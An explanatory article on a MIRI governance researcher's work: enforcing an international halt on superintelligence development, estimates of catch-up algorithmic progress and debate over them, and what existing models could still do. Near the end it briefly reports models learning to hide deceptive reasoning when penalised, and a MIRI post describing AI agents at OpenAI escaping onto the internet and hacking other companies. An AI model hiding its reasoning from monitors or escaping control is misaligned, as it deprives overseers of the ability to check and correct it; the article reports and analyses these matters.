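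Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate action, but that promise would not bind countries outside the agreement.

### Would members cheat in secret?

Scher answered this objection in a November post for MIRI. He expected leaders to accept very intrusive checks if they believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so he focused on whether the checks would work. He thought that monitoring would catch nearly all new chips and the vast majority of existing ones. He guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. He expected that number to shrink as chips wore out and inspectors found more of them, and thought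 it was probably too low to be a major concern.

The team's own table makes that less reassuring. A state that gathered 10,000 hidden chips in one place would pass the Strict Threshold in just over a day and could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, 300 times the limit. Scher's answer therefore depends on hidden chips being scattered, someone noticing a large site, or the research limits holding.

He guessed that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate if the 500 most important people stopped working on it. Inspectors could keep track of that many people. Taking away their chips would help less, because early evidence suggested that researchers had developed about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100 chips. The list of approved methods would at least stop a secret project from testing its ideas at larger scale on monitored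 chips.

All this assumes that people do the research. Scher wrote that, as far as he knew, AI systems were not yet good enough to drive progress, but that verification would become harder if they became so. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading companies, so inspectors would also have to examine what existing models were working on. Scher had given this as a reason to hurry, but he had also warned in his talk that a government expecting inspectors in a year might use the time to build a secret data centre.

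If the checks proved too weak, Scher expected governments to pay for better ones and to threaten the AI infrastructure of any country that refused them. He called this "verification at gunpoint". His position is consistent, but under it, peace between nuclear powers would depend on how each judges incomplete evidence about the other.

### Would other countries carry on?

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

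MIRI answered this objection mainly by pointing to the supply of chips. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, outsiders could hardly make advanced chips or replace worn-out ones. Members would get access to shared computing and the right to run AI under supervision. Countries that stayed out would face export controls, bans on their AI services and possibly sabotage. A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters. The team conceded that a halt that did not cover the whole world could not remove the risk entirely, because researchers outside it might eventually find methods that need few chips.

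A commenter asked what would stop a wealthy Latin American drug cartel, which could buy up chips that nobody was allowed to use. Scher called it a good case study and replied that chips would keep their value because owners could still run existing models on them, and that governments would fight chip smuggling as they do the smuggling of nuclear weapons materials. He also thought few people had the necessary skills and most of them would be under strong social pressure not to help. His reply is stronger against cartels than against states, which can protect a laboratory and its staff.

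### Cost and concentration of power

One outside critic preferred to let AI advance slowly under tight control, and thought that a ban on AI research would seriously harm alignment research. The critic wanted safety researchers to study the most capable models that people can control, and to use them as assistants. The critic had also helped run several war games of such a regime, in which it often broke down. Another participant replied that the governing body could grant more computing power to a safety team that needed it.

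The disagreement depends on whether people can get useful safety work out of more capable AI before it becomes too dangerous to handle. In early 2024, Scher had described to Gillen a procedure for doing this. In the draft, he and his co-authors accept that automating alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

They also recognise that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise AI chips. They argue that the current course is worse, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. But the draft provides little control by several countries, because the Executive Council can amend the agreement by its own consensus, without a vote of the other members.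 At the start, two governments could therefore rewrite the rules for everyone.

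## Algorithmic progress, new researchers and a wider public role, 2026

The draft agreement sets fixed limits on training compute, so how long it stays useful depends on how fast developers learn to get the same results with less compute. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart relied on an estimate that training efficiency improved about 3× a year. On 24 December 2025 Scher published his own analysis, concluding that the rate was probably several times higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarises the analysis.

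### Measuring catch-up progress

Scher measured catch-up algorithmic progress, which is how fast the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls once a model has reached that level. This rate affects how soon smaller developers can copy what a leading company has done. People also use "algorithmic progress" to mean the improvement that better algorithms bring to the most capable models, which Scher did not measure. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires estimating how well older methods would have worked at a scale that nobody tried.

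The 3× figure came from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They focused on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Scher studied models from March 2023 to September 2025 and included gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

He took most of his compute figures from the research group Epoch AI and corrected a few that he believed were wrong. To measure capabilities, he used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. He set thresholds five points apart on the index. For each threshold, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped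 him substantially with the work.

| Index score reached | Yearly fall in compute | Models on the line | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 70× | 3 | 5 |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | 8 |
| 20 | 9× | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | 9 |
| 30 | 17× | 5 | 8 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | 8 |
| 40 | 17× | 6 | 8 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | 8 |
| 50 | 2× | 2 | 0 |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | 0 |
| 60 | 6× | 2 | 0 |

He chose the weights by judgement. He gave less weight to the lowest scores because GPT-4, which scored 21.5, was the first model in his data to pass all of them, although a weaker model had passed at least the first of them. He gave no weight to the highest scores because he had only weeks of data for them. The weighted average was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which he rounded to 60×. At that rate, the compute requirement halves every two months. The median line gave 16× a year, or a halving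 about every three months.

The higher figure depends heavily on the row for a score of 45. That line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Scher acknowledged that algorithms had not improved tenfold in a week. Without that row, his other weights give about 25×, while the median stays at 16×.

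He thought progress of 20× a year, less than the figure in his headline, was likely for the previous couple of years and the next one. His 80% confidence interval ran from 2× to 200×, and the low end is slower than the old estimate.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Qwen. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on the tests. That is equivalent to a saving of about 40× a year, which fits his estimates. The comparison is a weak test, though, since Scher chose the newer model partly because he expected it to be especially efficient. It also writes much longer answers, which made it more expensive to run than the older model.

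By Scher's weighting, the price per token of a given level of capability was falling about 82× a year, but that figure doesn't account for answers getting longer. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) allowed for this and found a fall of 5× to 10× a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about 3× a year to better algorithms. Scher treated these trends as only a small reason to favour lower rates of algorithmic progress, because the cost of running a model is not directly comparable with the cost of training it.

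### What 20× a year does to a fixed limit

Scher left the consequences for governance out of his post for lack of time, but the draft agreement's thresholds can illustrate them. Suppose that training a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is the Strict Threshold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 20 each year, it would take 5 × 10²² FLOP after one year and 2.5 × 10²¹ after two. By then the run would be below the Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP, and a developer would not need approval for it.

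| Yearly fall in compute | Time for a capability to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years |
| 20× | 18 months |
| 60× | 13 to 14 months |
| 200× | 10 months |

To keep its original effect at 20× a year, the Strict Threshold would have to fall to a twentieth of its value every year.

The decline under a halt should be slower than the table suggests, because the agreement would also restrict research. Part of the catch-up comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A reader of the post thought this made the result less alarming, since a cheap model might be possible only after someone has paid for an expensive one. A halt would stop developers from producing better models to distill from, though the existing ones would remain.

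The figure also applies only to capabilities that some model already has. It shows how quickly today's abilities could spread to small, hidden clusters. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no starting point for calculating when a small cluster could train one.

### Criticism and later estimates

The most detailed criticism came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who first objected that the results depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison. He suggested separate estimates for catching up with models like those and with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

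Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted estimate fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he thought the drop was sizeable for removing only two data points, and he preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

Shah also thought the spread of the results showed the method was unreliable. The figure for a single capability level ranged from 1.15× to more than 10¹⁶× a year, depending on which models Scher included. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any particular number. The lower results were still mostly above 3×, and he admitted he should already have known that 3× was too low, since it covered only pre-training.

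They disagreed more about what the method counts as progress. Shah expected it to overstate the rate because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Scher asked how this differed from adopting the transformer, which everyone counts as an algorithmic improvement. Shah answered that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total compute a capability required, but reasoning had made it less reliable.

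Scher considered running costs a minor matter for catastrophic risk. He cited research in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, well within the budget of many criminals. Shah agreed that cost would hardly matter for a catastrophically dangerous task, but he thought models were far from being able to do one and that costs did matter for the useful work they could do. How much running costs matter for governance depends on the threat. A small group that wants one dangerous result can afford long answers from a model, but a state that wants millions of automated researchers has to pay to run them all and would need many chips.

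Scher offered to bet on his forecast. Shah said that a bet would have to reach six or seven figures to be worth his time, and published a forecast of his own instead. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. They predicted the smallest amount of training compute that would achieve a score of 65 by 29 September 2026:

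| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | About 13× |

Scher noted with some surprise that the two forecasts were close. Shah added that this measure would probably overstate what he meant by catch-up progress, so he still expected the underlying rate to be lower. A fair check of the forecasts needs scores on the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected Artificial Analysis to keep changing the tests.

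Scher had warned in the post that some of the older index scores were estimates and that Artificial Analysis had not explained how it made them. Another reader thought he should have given this more attention, since the early parts of the trend lines depend on those scores. Scher repeated the calculation using only models from July 2024 onwards and got a median of about 17× and a weighted estimate of about 70×. He also withdrew a criticism of a rival index from Epoch AI after learning that he had looked at the wrong data.

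Ho and colleagues had already used almost the same method in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They found rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and considered the method less reliable than their main one. Scher doubted this because their main analysis depended on just 12 models from three generations of Llama. Their median is close to his own and to Shah's forecast, and a rate of 10× to 20× has better support than the 60× in his title.

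*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, gives a later and much lower estimate, but of a narrower quantity. It puts the gains in core learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer and the correct settings for it, at less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year. The essay attributes much of the remaining improvement to better data, including data that larger models generate for smaller ones. Its author wrote it quickly and claimed no expertise.

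One example in the essay does bear on Scher's figure. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, and seven years later a model called nanochat matched it for $73, about 600× less. The author guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this. The remaining 100× is about 2× a year, the bottom of Scher's interval. But GPT-2 is far weaker than the models Scher studied, and he has said he would not be surprised if progress was considerably faster now than in 2020.

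If the essay is right about data, much of the catch-up would continue even under a ban on research into learning algorithms. An agreement would also have to control how developers use existing models to train new ones.

### What existing models might still be able to do

A halt on training larger models leaves developers with the models they already have. In 2026 Scher argued that nobody can determine an upper limit on what those models could do. The difficulty is elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities, which includes better prompts, longer reasoning, further training, activation steering, and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps).

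As a test case, Scher asked whether today's best models could automate 95% of current AI research and development tasks if a strong team spent four years working on them with a tenth of the compute used to pre-train them. He thought most people worried about extinction from AI would say no, but he saw no way to prove them right.

One way would be to try very hard with a single model, but developers have little reason to do so. OpenAI was releasing a new best model about every three and a half months, so work on an old one quickly lost its value. The tasks also changed, from chatbots in 2023 and 2024 to programming agents in 2025 and 2026. Scher thought the last model researchers had fully explored was BERT, a 2018 language model that thousands of people studied for years. He noted that the public had seen no reasoning models until late 2024, and expected that more such methods remained to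 be found.

He thought it plausible that thousands of independent groups, working for a few years, could adapt existing models to automate almost all current AI research and much other intellectual work without any new pre-training. If so, AI could become much more capable during a pause, and a later pause would give these groups more powerful models to start from.

The lack of an upper limit is a reason for caution, but it does not make the test case likely. Better evidence comes from an interview that Scher cited in another discussion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had worked from the same base model, produced by a single pre-training run, between April 2024 and December 2025. OpenAI's products improved greatly in that time.

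The draft agreement would block some of this work. It limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP per run, and a tenth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is nearly four times that. The limit would not affect prompting or scaffolding, which need no training, so the agreement would have to rely on its research restrictions to control them.

Scher has become somewhat more hopeful that governments could pause AI development. He wrote that a US government intervention in 2026 was evidence that the government could restrain development quickly, and that he should have given this possibility more weight beforehand. He still thought effective, lasting pauses could be much harder to achieve in other circumstances.

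### Fellows and new researchers

On 16 December 2025 the Technical Governance Team announced a research fellowship for 2026. MIRI has published two of the fellows' projects. One covers how trusted execution environments could help inspectors monitor AI without exposing private data. The other covers what happens to training compute thresholds when developers improve results by using more compute to run a model, the shift that Scher and Shah had argued about.

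In July 2026 the team published a SPAR project on interconnect limits, the mechanism that Scher and Thiergart had worked out in most detail. That year it also published work on data leaks from untrusted data centres, whether society would respond to warning shots from AI, and common questions about compute verification. MIRI's blog index lists no authors or supervisors for any of these, so they are evidence of the team's direction but cannot be credited to Scher.

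On 9 September 2026 the team published *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI Governance Research*, which contains reading lists and advice. Scher posted it from his own forum account. Elsewhere on the forum he recommended the team's 2025 research agenda and described its draft agreement as a goal for the whole field of AI governance.

### Speaking for himself and for MIRI

Scher still writes about alignment. In 2026 he took part in a discussion about the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. If developers penalise deceptive reasoning directly, a model may learn to hide it. Another writer argued that the same thing happens when developers notice a problem in the reasoning and change the training data in response. Scher thought that changing the data would put much less pressure on the model to hide its reasoning than penalising it directly. He said that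 nobody knew how much less, but that researchers could probably measure it.

He also talked with Claude Opus 4.5 about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, and then posted a message in which Claude called the case against Anthropic's strategy compelling. Scher had tried not to steer the conversation, although he had asked Claude to consider including one point that concerned him personally. He did not treat the message as strong evidence of what Claude believes. In one reply, Claude had put the chance that MIRI's critique was right at perhaps 30% to 40%, then called it "probably more right than wrong". Scher pointed out the contradiction and judged Claude's beliefs on the subject to be fragile.

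He states on his forum profile that such posts are his personal opinions. The July 2026 podcast carried MIRI's name and reached people outside the forums. In it he compares AI with other technologies, discusses what prevents governments from controlling AI properly, and explains how countries could verify an agreement.

That autumn MIRI published a statement by Scher, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, chief executive Malo Bourgon and president Nate Soares endorsed on the institute's behalf. Scher opens with MIRI's two decades of warnings about extinction from superintelligent AI, and notes that the policy world has only recently become aware of the danger.

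The institute had a larger audience by then. On 16 September, a post by Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had marked a year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their bestselling book of the same name. It described a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI had escaped onto the internet and hacked other companies. Another MIRI update that autumn mentioned calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible industry-wide slowdown.

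MIRI lists Scher's current post as researcher on the Technical Governance Team.
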